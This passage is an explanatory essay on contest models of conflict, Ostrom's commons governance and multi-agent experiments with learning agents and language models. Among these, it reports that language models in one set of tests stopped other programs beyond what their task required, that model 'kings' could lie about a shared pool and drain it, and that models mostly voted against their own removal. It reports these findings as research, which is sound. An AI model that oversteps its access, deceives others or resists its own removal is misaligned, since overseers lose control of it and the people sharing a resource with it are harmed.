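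The top agent in each group seems to have got there by luck. The 300 groups produced 248 different hierarchies, and all but 17 of these ranked the agents from first to last, with no cycles in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. Six agents can be ranked in 720 ways. If about 283 groups were each assigned one of these rankings at random, roughly 234 different rankings would be expected, which is close to the 231 observed.

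The linear hierarchies are more surprising than the variety, because only about 2% of groups would form one if chance settled each pair separately. An agent that learns to play hawk against one opponent probably becomes more likely to try it against others, since it uses the same neural network for all of them.

Rachum and colleagues found that the difference between dominant and subordinate agents shrank as they more often replaced the opponent's identity with a random number. They also put two experienced agents into a group with four untrained ones, which took over the identities of agents from the original group. About 80% of the dominance relationships among the newcomers themselves came to match those in the original group, compared with 50% by chance. The experienced agents fought some newcomers and yielded to others, which probably made some newcomers bolder than the rest.

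The game's payoffs already put the agents in conflict, so the experiment can't show which conditions turn agents into rivals. But it does show that the same four properties can lead to very different amounts of fighting, depending on whether agents can recognise each other. Hierarchies may also be less stable among agents that learn quickly. In preliminary runs with faster learning, agents held a rank for a while and then switched to another.

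### Choosing how hard to fight

In Hawk–Dove an agent either fights or yields, but real competitors also choose how much to spend on fighting. Economists study this choice with contest models. In the simplest one, two agents compete for a prize worth V, and each agent's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. An agent that spends x against a rival spending y expects

V × x/(x + y) − x

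An agent should keep adding effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by one unit. This happens when Vy/(x + y)² = 1. If both agents do this, x = y = V/4.

With a prize of 100, each agent spends 25, has an even chance of winning and expects to come out 25 ahead. Together they spend half the prize on the contest. Both would be better off spending nothing and splitting the prize, but then either could win all of it by spending a tiny amount.

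The total waste grows with the number of competitors. Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, analyses the same contest with n agents, each of which spends a fraction (n − 1)/n² of the prize. If the prize is 100, ten agents spend 9 each, or 90 in all, and each comes out only 1 ahead.

The outcome also depends on how strongly effort affects the result. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe a more general version in which the chance of winning is

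xᵐ/(xᵐ + yᵐ)

The number m is the decisiveness of conflict. When m is low, luck plays a large part and extra effort helps only a little. When m is high, the side that spends more nearly always wins. Each agent's equilibrium effort is mV/4, which for a prize of 100 gives:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with twice the rival's effort | Effort by each agent | Each agent's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
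| **0.5** | 59% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| **1** | 67% | 25 | 25 |
| **2** | 80% | 50 | 0 |

In *Anarchy*, Skaperdas (2005) suggests that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War made fighting more decisive than it had been with medieval feudal levies. But such comparisons are informal, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate these functions from data.

A built-in advantage for one side reduces the effort of both. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) represents the advantage as ψ, one side's chance of winning when both spend the same. With m = 1, each side spends ψ(1 − ψ)V. If a defender behind a narrow door has ψ = 0.8, each side spends 16 on a prize of 100, instead of the 25 they would spend if evenly matched. The defender expects to net 64 and the intruder only 4. This fits the suggestion that fighting may decrease once one agent controls the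 door.

### When a standoff can last

The prize in these contests is fixed, but agents often fight over things they also have to produce. In the "guns versus butter" model, each agent divides its resources between production and fighting, and the winner takes everything both have produced. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if two equally productive agents each start with R, they each put mR/(m + 1) into fighting. With R = 100 and m = 1, each puts 50 into fighting, so together they produce 100 instead of 200.

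A poorer agent may fight just as hard as a richer one. Suppose one agent starts with 60, the other with 40, and m = 1. Each spends 25 on fighting, which leaves them producing 35 and 15. Each can expect half of the combined 50, so the richer agent's lead disappears. Hirshleifer called this tendency the paradox of power. The poorer agent has less to lose by neglecting its own production, because the other agent produces most of what they are fighting over.

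Being better at production can make an agent less likely to win a fight. In Skaperdas's version, when m = 1, an agent four times as productive as its rival puts half as much into fighting, because each unit it puts into weapons would have produced more output. It therefore has a one-in-three chance of winning. These results need not hold if the agents produce different things that are more useful together, or if they dislike risk.

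Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asked when agents can go on like this without an authority to keep order. He called such a system anarchy, "not chaos but rather a spontaneous order". It can last only if fighting is not too decisive and each agent earns enough to survive. Otherwise it breaks up or gives way to something more organised, such as a hierarchy.

The first condition matters because high decisiveness turns a small lead into a large one. An agent that outspends its rival by 20% wins 52% of the time if m = 0.5, but 86% if m = 10. The second condition can fail even when peace would leave both agents with plenty. In the example with R = 100 and m = 1, each agent expects to end up with 50. If each needs 60, they can't both survive, although each would have had 100 without fighting.

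In Hirshleifer's model of single agents, the system breaks down abruptly once decisiveness passes a certain value above 1. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, found that groups can remain stable at high decisiveness, although they become gradually easier to destabilize. The results differ because each member would rather leave the fighting to the rest of its group. This collective action problem limits the group's total effort.

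### Testing the contest model on people

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, tested a model of this kind in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people. They compared participants' choices with two predictions: the Nash equilibrium, which involves wasteful fighting, and the choices that would earn the group the most.

The equilibrium was by far the better prediction. But participants drifted somewhat towards cooperation, and by the sixteenth round they were further from the equilibrium than they were overall. The drift was greater when people kept the same partner than when partners changed every round, which suggests some pairs were learning to trust each other.

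The experiments also supported the paradox of power. According to *The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008), the paradox fails only when conflict is decisive enough for the richer side to pull further ahead.

Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues later extended the game to include what happens after a fight. When people met repeatedly, they put much less effort into taking from each other, mainly because some groups stopped fighting altogether, though often only after a lot of early conflict. Even without repeated meetings, fighting could fall if losers could destroy resources after a defeat, because winners then stood to gain less.

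The equilibrium therefore predicts behavior fairly well when people meet as strangers, but less well when they know they will meet again. *War and Conflict in Economics*, a review of such models, reports that laboratory and field data often confirm the basic predictions but also challenge the way economists usually model conflict.

### When the other agent is worth having around

In all of these games, each agent would be better off if the other disappeared. Wolfpack, the second game of Leibo and colleagues, reverses this. Two learning agents, the "wolves", chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The idea is that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one.

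The prey is not rival in use between the wolves, because a second wolf at the capture adds to the first one's reward. In the gathering model's terms, an agent harvests less alone than it does in peace with a partner. If an agent earned 0.3 a step alone and 0.5 with a partner, it would lose 4.2 units by removing the partner for 25 steps, in addition to whatever it gave up to make the attack.

Leibo and colleagues varied the bonus for a joint capture and the distance within which a wolf counted as present. The wolves hunted together more often when either was larger. Some learned to find each other first and then go after the prey together. In other cases, one wolf learned to find the prey and wait beside it for the other to arrive.

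The learning method was the same as in Gathering, where scarcity produced attacks, so the method alone does not make agents hostile or friendly. The two games could also share a payoff structure, since both contained Prisoner's Dilemmas when Leibo and colleagues reduced each game to a choice between cooperating and defecting.

Attacking was the harder skill to learn in Gathering, but in Wolfpack it was hunting together, because each wolf had to keep track of its partner. This is why larger neural networks led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. A more capable agent is better at whichever skill earns more reward, so greater ability could make rivalry either more or less likely.

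Joint rewards didn't remove every reason to defect in Wolfpack. Agents with a higher discount factor hunted alone more often, just as they attacked more in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues explain this effect only in Gathering. Wolves also couldn't attack their partners, so defecting in Wolfpack meant failing to cooperate rather than interfering. A fuller test would give the wolves a beam and check whether they stopped using it as the bonus for joint captures rose.

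### Fear, mistakes, spite and deals

An agent in the gathering model attacks only for the extra harvest, but fear of being attacked can give it another reason. Suppose F = 1, T = 25 and c = 10. An attacker then loses 12.5 in all and gains only 10.6, so the agent should leave the other alone. But if the other agent is about to attack, striking first also spares the agent from being the victim. A victim loses 10.6 while it is away but gets an extra 2.5 by using the whole source during the attack, so it ends up 8.1 behind. If striking first is sure to prevent the other's attack, it is worthwhile when the agent thinks the chance of that attack is above about 23%.

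Fear of being attacked can lead an agent to attack even when there is no shortage. At F = 2 with no fixed penalty for attacking, an agent that attacks gives up 4.9 and gains nothing, but it would lose 21.1 if it were removed for 25 steps. It should therefore strike first if it thinks the other agent is more than 23% likely to attack. The other agent has no reason to attack over food unless it has misjudged the supply, but it may also attack out of fear.

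Misjudging the supply can alone lead an agent into a losing attack. An agent that believes F is 1 when it is really 2 expects to gain 8.1 from a free attack but loses 4.9. Garfinkel and Skaperdas list misperception among the traditional explanations of war, along with irrationality and each side knowing things the other does not.

Spite enters the calculation the same way fear does. If an agent values each unit the other loses at more than 0.23 of a unit of its own, it will attack at F = 2 to harm the other.

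Bargaining, by contrast, can prevent an attack even when the attacker would gain from it. With F = 1, c = 1 and T = 25, the attacker would gain a net 7.1 from attacking and the victim would again lose 8.1, so both would prefer a payment from the victim of anything between 7.1 and 8.1. The deal fails if the attacker can take the payment and attack anyway, which is a commitment problem.

Deals become more attractive when fighting destroys more. Skaperdas adds that most people dislike gambling on large stakes, and that war can leave each side with a poor mix of resources. For example, the winner may get all the disputed land but have too few people to work it, while the loser has the people but too little land.

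But a peaceful deal does not necessarily save what the agents spend preparing to fight. In the contest for a prize of 100, each agent might spend 25 on weapons because it needs them to get a good deal, and the two might then agree to split the prize without using them. Together they would still have wasted half the prize's value.

The gathering model also leaves out overuse, since F stays the same however much the agents take. Suppose two agents together would run the source down to 0.4 units a step, while one alone would keep it at 1. Each gets 0.2 if neither attacks, so being alone is worth an extra 0.8 a step instead of 0.5, which makes an attack more tempting. The attack would also raise the total harvest, much as tagging did among the twelve learners. With many agents at the source, removing one would do little to stop the decline.

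## Rules that change the environment

A rule can make an attack unprofitable without changing what either agent wants. In the gathering model with F = 1, c = 1 and T = 25, the attacker makes a net gain of 7.1. A fine has the same effect as a higher c, but if guards catch only half of all attackers, it must exceed 14.2 to make attacks unprofitable. If the guards instead bring the victim back after 5 steps, the attacker gains 2.3 but gives up 3.5. If the victim's place immediately goes to the next agent in a queue, the attacker gains nothing.

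None of these rules increases the food supply. The agents still don't have enough, and they may start competing for a place in the queue or for control of the guards. A rule can therefore end a rivalry or only change what the agents compete for.

### Rules that users make for themselves

Hardin concluded that people would ruin a commons unless an outside authority imposed rules. Elinor Ostrom looked for cases where users had made their own rules. As Ostrom recalls, her team screened more than 500 case studies and found comparable information on 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Of the fishing groups, 33 had informal rules about who could fish in a place and how, and 11 had no organisation.

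Ostrom hoped to find particular rules that led to success, but the rules varied too much from place to place. Her team counted 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about what users may do there. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) instead described what long-lasting systems had in common and failed ones lacked. The table gives her eight "design principles" in their later, revised form. The last column, which is not Ostrom's, relates them to the four properties.

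| Principle | What it requires | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear boundaries** | People know who may use the resource and where it ends | Excludability |
| **Rules that fit** | Limits suit local conditions, and costs are in proportion to benefits | Scarcity, by limiting demand |
| **A say in the rules** | Most of those affected can help to change them | None of the four directly |
| **Monitoring** | Users, or people who answer to them, watch the harvest and the resource | Excludability |
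| **Graduated sanctions** | Penalties start very low and rise for repeat offenders | The gain from taking too much |
| **Quick, cheap settlement of disputes** | Users have somewhere local to take a conflict | Reversibility, if a wrongly taken share goes back |
| **Recognition** | The government accepts the users' right to make rules | None of the four directly |
| **Nested layers** | Larger systems have several levels of organisation | None of the four directly |

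No principle reduces rivalry in use, since two farmers cannot water two fields with the same water.

A later review of over 100 studies found that two-thirds supported the principles. That is respectable, but the principles are broad enough that deciding whether a given village satisfies them takes some judgment. Ostrom also reports that her team found no case of harvesters responding to a violation by permanently ending cooperation. The earlier calculation about retaliation in the Prisoner's Dilemma assumed that response, so it explains why threats can work in theory better than it describes what communities do.

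Irrigation in Nepal illustrates several of the principles. A canal passes some farms before it reaches others, so farmers near the head can take too much water and leave those at the tail short. Ostrom's *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* reports that where farmers run the canals, they hold annual meetings, talk informally in between, make their own agreements, appoint monitors and penalise people who break the rules.

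Wai Fung Lam compared farmer-run irrigation systems with government-run ones on the physical condition of the canals, the water that reached the tail end in different seasons, and the crops. The farmer-run systems did significantly better on all three after Lam allowed for environmental differences. They also performed better in a later, larger database of 229 systems.

The farmers' rules replaced the advantage of living upstream with shares that most people respected, though they did not make water plentiful. The water at the tail end of the canals is a sign that upstream farmers held back. But nobody assigned villages to the two systems at random, and villagers who get on well may be more likely to build and run their own canals. An earlier comparison across countries provides weaker evidence. In it, 18 of 25 farmer-run systems performed well. For the 12 government-run systems, Ostrom's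 lecture gives both 40% and a count of seven, which would be 58%. If the count is right, chance could easily explain the gap between the two groups.

### Five rights instead of one

Ownership sounds like a single thing that an agent has or lacks. In 1992 Schlager and Ostrom divided it into five rights that the users of a shared resource may hold:

- **Access:** the right to enter.
- **Withdrawal:** the right to take something away, such as fish or water.
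- **Management:** the right to improve the resource and regulate how others use it.
- **Exclusion:** the right to decide who gets any of the first three.
- **Alienation:** the right to sell or lease the other four.

The fishers and farmers in Ostrom's cases often held several property rights in a resource they could not sell, and these rights were enough to support working rules. Many scholars had assumed that people who could not sell a resource had no property rights in it.

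The division also helps explain why language models interfered so often in the tests by Xie and colleagues. To train a model, an agent needs access to the machine and the right to use its memory. The agents in the tests could also stop other programs, which gave them a power of exclusion that their task did not require. An administrator who withheld that power would prevent the interference, but memory would still be short, and the agent would have to wait or try to persuade the administrator to move the other job.

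### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Field cases differ in too many ways to show which part of a rule matters. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) therefore tests promises (the covenants) and penalties (the sword) separately and together.

In each session, eight people divided tokens between a market with a fixed return and a shared resource, which paid less per token as the group put more in. The group earned most with 36 tokens in the shared resource, but the Nash equilibrium was 64. The ratio is the same as in the fishery example, where eight owners would run 16/9 as many boats as one owner. At the equilibrium, the group would make only about 40% of the extra profit available. People who could not communicate put in more than 64, so they did even worse.

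The researchers then changed the rules after ten rounds:

- **Talk:** People could meet face to face, but still made their choices in private and learned only the group's total. They agreed on limits, mostly kept to them, and scolded the unknown culprits when the total was too high. Joint earnings rose greatly.
- **Fines:** People could pay a fee to fine someone else. A purely selfish player would never pay it, yet many did, mostly to fine those who took too much. Earnings rose before the fees and fines, but fell once these were subtracted. A few fines looked like revenge.
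- **Both:** Groups could talk and decide whether to adopt fines. Those that adopted them reached 90% of the best possible earnings, even after subtracting the fines.

The last figure comes only from groups that chose to have fines, and groups that can agree on a penalty may already be unusually cooperative.

In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010), including Ostrom, repeated the comparison in a faster and more realistic setting. In 33 groups of five, 165 people collected regrowing tokens from an on-screen grid much like the one the students with private plots had shared. Each four-minute period began with 210 tokens. A greedy group would collect only a few more than that, while a careful one could collect up to 665. Before some periods people could exchange text messages, and during some they could give up one token to take two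 from someone else.

Each group played three periods with talk, fines or both, and three with neither. Half of the treatments began with the rules and half ended with them:

| Rule | Effect while it applied | Effect after it ended |
|---|---|---|
| **Talk** | Slower harvesting and higher earnings | Earnings did not fall significantly |
| **Fines** | Lower earnings, even before subtracting fees and fines | – |
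| **Talk and fines** | Fines helped only in combination with talk | Earnings fell significantly |

With neither rule, groups took all the tokens on the grid in about 90 seconds. When they could talk, they often agreed to wait for a set time before anyone harvested, so that the tokens could spread.

Fines alone raised gross earnings in a 1992 experiment but lowered them in a 2010 one. In the 1992 experiment, people chose how much to take and could then fine each other in a separate step. In the 2010 experiment, they had to do both at once, without having agreed on how much was too much. Many said they held back from fining for fear of retaliation, and people who were fined retaliated 13% of the time. When people could talk beforehand, retaliation fell to 9%, and they mainly fined those who broke an agreement.

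Even so, agreements did not last as well in groups that had both talked and used fines. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues suggest that fining weakens cooperation. The reverse is also possible, because a group whose members keep breaking their promises has more reason to fine them.

The success of talking is hard to explain with the four properties alone. Talking does not make tokens less rival or less scarce, and nobody has to keep a promise. But it can change what each person expects the others to do. Someone who would gladly wait, but fears that another person will take all the tokens, has less to fear after everyone has agreed to wait. This does not explain why people with a selfish reason to cheat mostly kept their word. Janssen wrote in a blog post about the experiment, *Science paper* (2010), that the team was not sure why talking had such a lasting effect.

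An imposed rule can limit harvesting less than communication does. In a study that Ostrom describes, villagers in five Colombian communities played a similar game under a regulation that set harvesting at the best level, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round. They harvested more than villagers in five other communities who had no regulation but could talk. With inspections that rare, a fine deters a selfish person only if it is more than 16 times the gain from cheating, so the result is evidence against weakly enforced rules rather than all outside rules. Bousquet (2011) combined several research methods and likewise concluded that good management depended more on whether users could communicate than on which type of rule they had.

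### Language models on a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the GovSim benchmark. In the fishing version, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses permanently. The group can catch 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely.

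Most of the models emptied the lake almost at once. Only four survived all 12 months in more than a tenth of runs: GPT-4o (53.3%), Claude 3 Opus (46.7%), GPT-4-turbo (40%) and Qwen-110B (20%). When Piatti and colleagues stopped these four from talking, overuse rose by 22%. As in the human experiments, the agents had used their conversations mostly to agree on limits.

But the models also had trouble with the arithmetic. When asked on their own how much to catch, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Survival rose by an average of four months when the researchers told each agent how much everyone could take before the stock shrank. Since this information changed no payoffs, much of the collapse came from miscalculation rather than greed.

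Agreements were also fragile. Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to stabilize, then added a fifth that pursued only its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, though in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Later models have done better, but later tests differ from the original. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran the fishery with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. When the lake was full-sized and agents could not make laws, 72.5% of groups reached the twelfth round with at least one member left. GPT-4o's figure was 53.3%, but it includes two scenarios that models found harder than fishing. Rehm's agents also had to catch 7 units a round to stay in the game, so some groups reached the end only after losing members.

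Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. Candidates proposed policies, the agents voted, and the winner led the discussion. Elected leadership raised survival time by 128.6% and the group's welfare by 55.4%. The winner could not force anyone to fish less, so these gains, like those from talk, came from agreement.

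When agents fish the same waters, changing their rewards does more to improve the total catch than to make the shares equal. *Kant-Q* (2026) describes reinforcement learners that fished one lake for a shared reward based only on their total catch. They kept the fish stock from collapsing and caught an average of 113 tons each, close to the sustainable maximum of 120, but some caught more than others. When the learning method gave every agent the same action, each caught 120 tons.

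### When the rules must decide who leaves

Rehm's main experiment let the agents write binding laws. Any agent could propose a law as a short computer program, which could limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or remove a member. If a majority approved, the simulation carried it out. The table shows how many groups reached the end without anyone starving, in 40 runs per condition:

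| Supply | Sustainable harvest, against a need of 35 | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plentiful** | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| **Just enough** | 35 on average | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| **Too little** | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help only when there was enough for everyone. Even that result is uncertain, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

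The lowest supply, 28 units, could sustain four agents but not five. Once the agents governed themselves, they competed through votes instead of over the lake. They often proposed removing a member, but a proposal passed 1.6% of the time when its preview named the agent to be removed. In a controlled replay of one such law, it won approval 8% of the time when the preview named someone who would be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen later. Most models were also less willing to vote for their own removal. Qwen 3.5 122B approved its own proposal in 85% of cases when the proposal removed another agent and in 3% when it removed Qwen's own agent.

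Rehm tested two other ways to avoid starvation, and each worked for 27.5% of groups. More time to reason improved rule-making, but every group that succeeded this way did so by removing members. The other was a starting reserve of 100 units, enough to cover a shortfall of 7 units a round for 14 rounds. Ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with the reserve kept all five members, so the extra supply removed most of the conflict.

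### Contracts and prices

A binding contract can remove the temptation in a social dilemma without changing the resource. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that exploits a cooperator gets 4 and leaves its victim with 0. Suppose both agents agree that the exploiter must pay the victim 2 in compensation:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
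| **Defect** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each agent now does best to cooperate whatever the other does, and any compensation above 1 would have the same effect. Both gain by signing, because without the contract they would get 1 each. Unlike the reward sharing that Willis and colleagues studied, the contract transfers no reward as long as both keep it. Among learning agents, the program that assigns the rewards can also transfer the compensation. Elsewhere, someone has to notice the breach and collect the compensation, and an agent permanently removed by an attack cannot claim anything.

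A price can divide a scarce resource without negotiation. Under the Kelly mechanism, a rule for sharing network capacity, each user offers a payment and gets a share of the capacity equal to its share of all payments. Each user's profit follows the same formula as in the contest model, with payments in place of effort. But the network's operator can use the payments, whereas effort put into weapons is lost. Even when users value capacity differently and bid selfishly, they get at least three-quarters of the best possible total value.

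In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Gemini Pro bid under this rule. When the whole capacity is worth 2 to each of two agents, each bids 0.5 and makes a profit of 0.5 at equilibrium. Agents prompted to consider only the current round moved to the equilibrium. With a different prompt and ten rounds, they lowered their bids together. In one game, the first agent bid 0.1 and the second 0.2, which gave the first a third of the capacity and a profit of 0.57. The first agent kept its bid at 0.1 to encourage the second to match it, since each would then make a profit of 0.9.

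That result gives little evidence of what models would do unprompted, because the second prompt told the agents that lower bids would benefit them all and advised them to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. Cooperation also failed among more than two agents when they could see only the total of all bids.

With low bids, the agents stop competing with each other over money but gain at the operator's expense. When both pay 0.1 instead of 0.5, the operator's income from the sale falls from 1 to 0.2.

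### The contest over the first share

Once a rule creates valuable rights, agents have a reason to compete over who gets them first. If officials announce that fishing quotas will depend on the next two years' catches, every crew has an incentive to fish harder during those years. The student groups that divided their grid into private plots avoided this problem only because the researchers had drawn the plots.

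Agents do compete for a permanent right, but the objection can exaggerate the cost of that contest, because the right can bring spending forward without increasing its present value. Suppose two crews compete for a quota worth 5 a year, with a yearly discount factor of 0.95. Owning the quota forever is worth 100, and the contest model with m = 1 predicts that each crew will spend 25 to win it. If they instead compete for it afresh every year, each spends only 1.25 a year, but the present value of that spending is also 25.

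How the resource is allocated matters more. In a lottery, effort has no effect on who wins, so m is zero and nobody gains by spending anything. In an auction, the winner pays, but somebody else receives the money. Both can still leave most of the resource with a few owners, since a rich agent can outbid the rest or buy up the winning tickets. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that platforms could respond with caps or priority queues if agents acting for well-resourced users monopolise things like appointment slots.

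### Who enforces the rules

Another objection is that self-made rules work only where someone stronger than the parties backs them. In the laboratory, people chose whom to fine, but the computer took the money, and nobody could refuse to pay or attack the person who had fined them. Ostrom's farmers and fishers mostly lived in countries with police and courts, and one of her principles is that the government should recognise the users' rules.

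A strong authority also has to know what people are doing. Ostrom cites a comparison of 163 forests, in which the 76 that governments had legally protected were no denser than the other 87. A separate study of 178 groups of forest users found a strong link between how much the groups monitored and how dense their forest was. Users are often in the forest anyway, so they can watch each other with less effort than an inspector can. They may still need outside help to deal with someone who ignores them.

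Rules are easier to enforce among programs on one computer, because the operating system already tracks what each program uses and can stop any of them.

### When one agent is much stronger

An agent that the others cannot punish has less reason to keep an agreement with them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an attacker with a discount factor of 0.9 gains 1 now but loses 2 at every later step if the victim stops cooperating, for a discounted total loss of 18. If a much stronger attacker loses only 0.1 per step from the victim's response, its total loss is 0.9, which is less than the 1 it gained, so it comes out ahead by attacking.

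*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested unequal power with four copies of a model that shared a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. Whatever they left in the pool doubled, up to $120. In each round, an agent earned a third of what it took and a quarter of what the group left behind. The agents could not talk to each other. The design follows a one-round experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker with 280 people.

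Among equals, all four chose at once and could take up to $30 each. A "boss" had the same limit but saw the others' choices before making its own. A "king" also chose last and could take everything that was left. In a fourth version, the king could lie to the others about the size of the pool. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds:

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
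|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| **GPT-5** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **o3** | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **o4-mini** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The high scores among equals do not show that models can reliably manage a shared resource. GPT-4o survived every run here but only 53.3% of runs in GovSim, partly because agents in Borah's game have less to gain from taking more. An agent that takes $3 gains $1 but loses $0.75 from its own share of the remaining pool.

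The kings' behaviour is harder to explain as self-interest. Suppose each peasant takes $15, which leaves $75. A king that takes all of it earns 25 and ends the game, while a king that takes $15 earns 20 and can repeat this for all 12 rounds, for a total of 240. Yet GPT-4o-mini's kings took about 96% of what was left and ended every game in the first round. When Borah put a similar question to the six models outside the game, they chose the more profitable long-term strategy in at least 92% of cases, so they could work out the better strategy but often did not act on it.

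Better judgment would therefore save some of these pools, but only while saving them benefits the king. In the surviving runs that Borah examined, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the final round, then took a large share. Yao and colleagues saw similar behavior in a separate production game. Agents retaliated when another agent broke a cooperative pattern, but in the last round they played purely for themselves. When one agent valued the good far more than the other, they stopped matching each other and played selfishly.

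Borah's kings had more power than their peasants but not more ability, since all four agents were copies of the same model. Other research also leaves open how well rules work among agents of very different ability. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* lists the effect of differences between users as one of two major puzzles that theorists have yet to solve. The comparison between bosses and kings suggests starting with a cap on how much the powerful agent can take. GPT-5's groups survived every run under a boss who could take at most $30 and none under a king without a limit, and a cap works without anyone having to punish the king.
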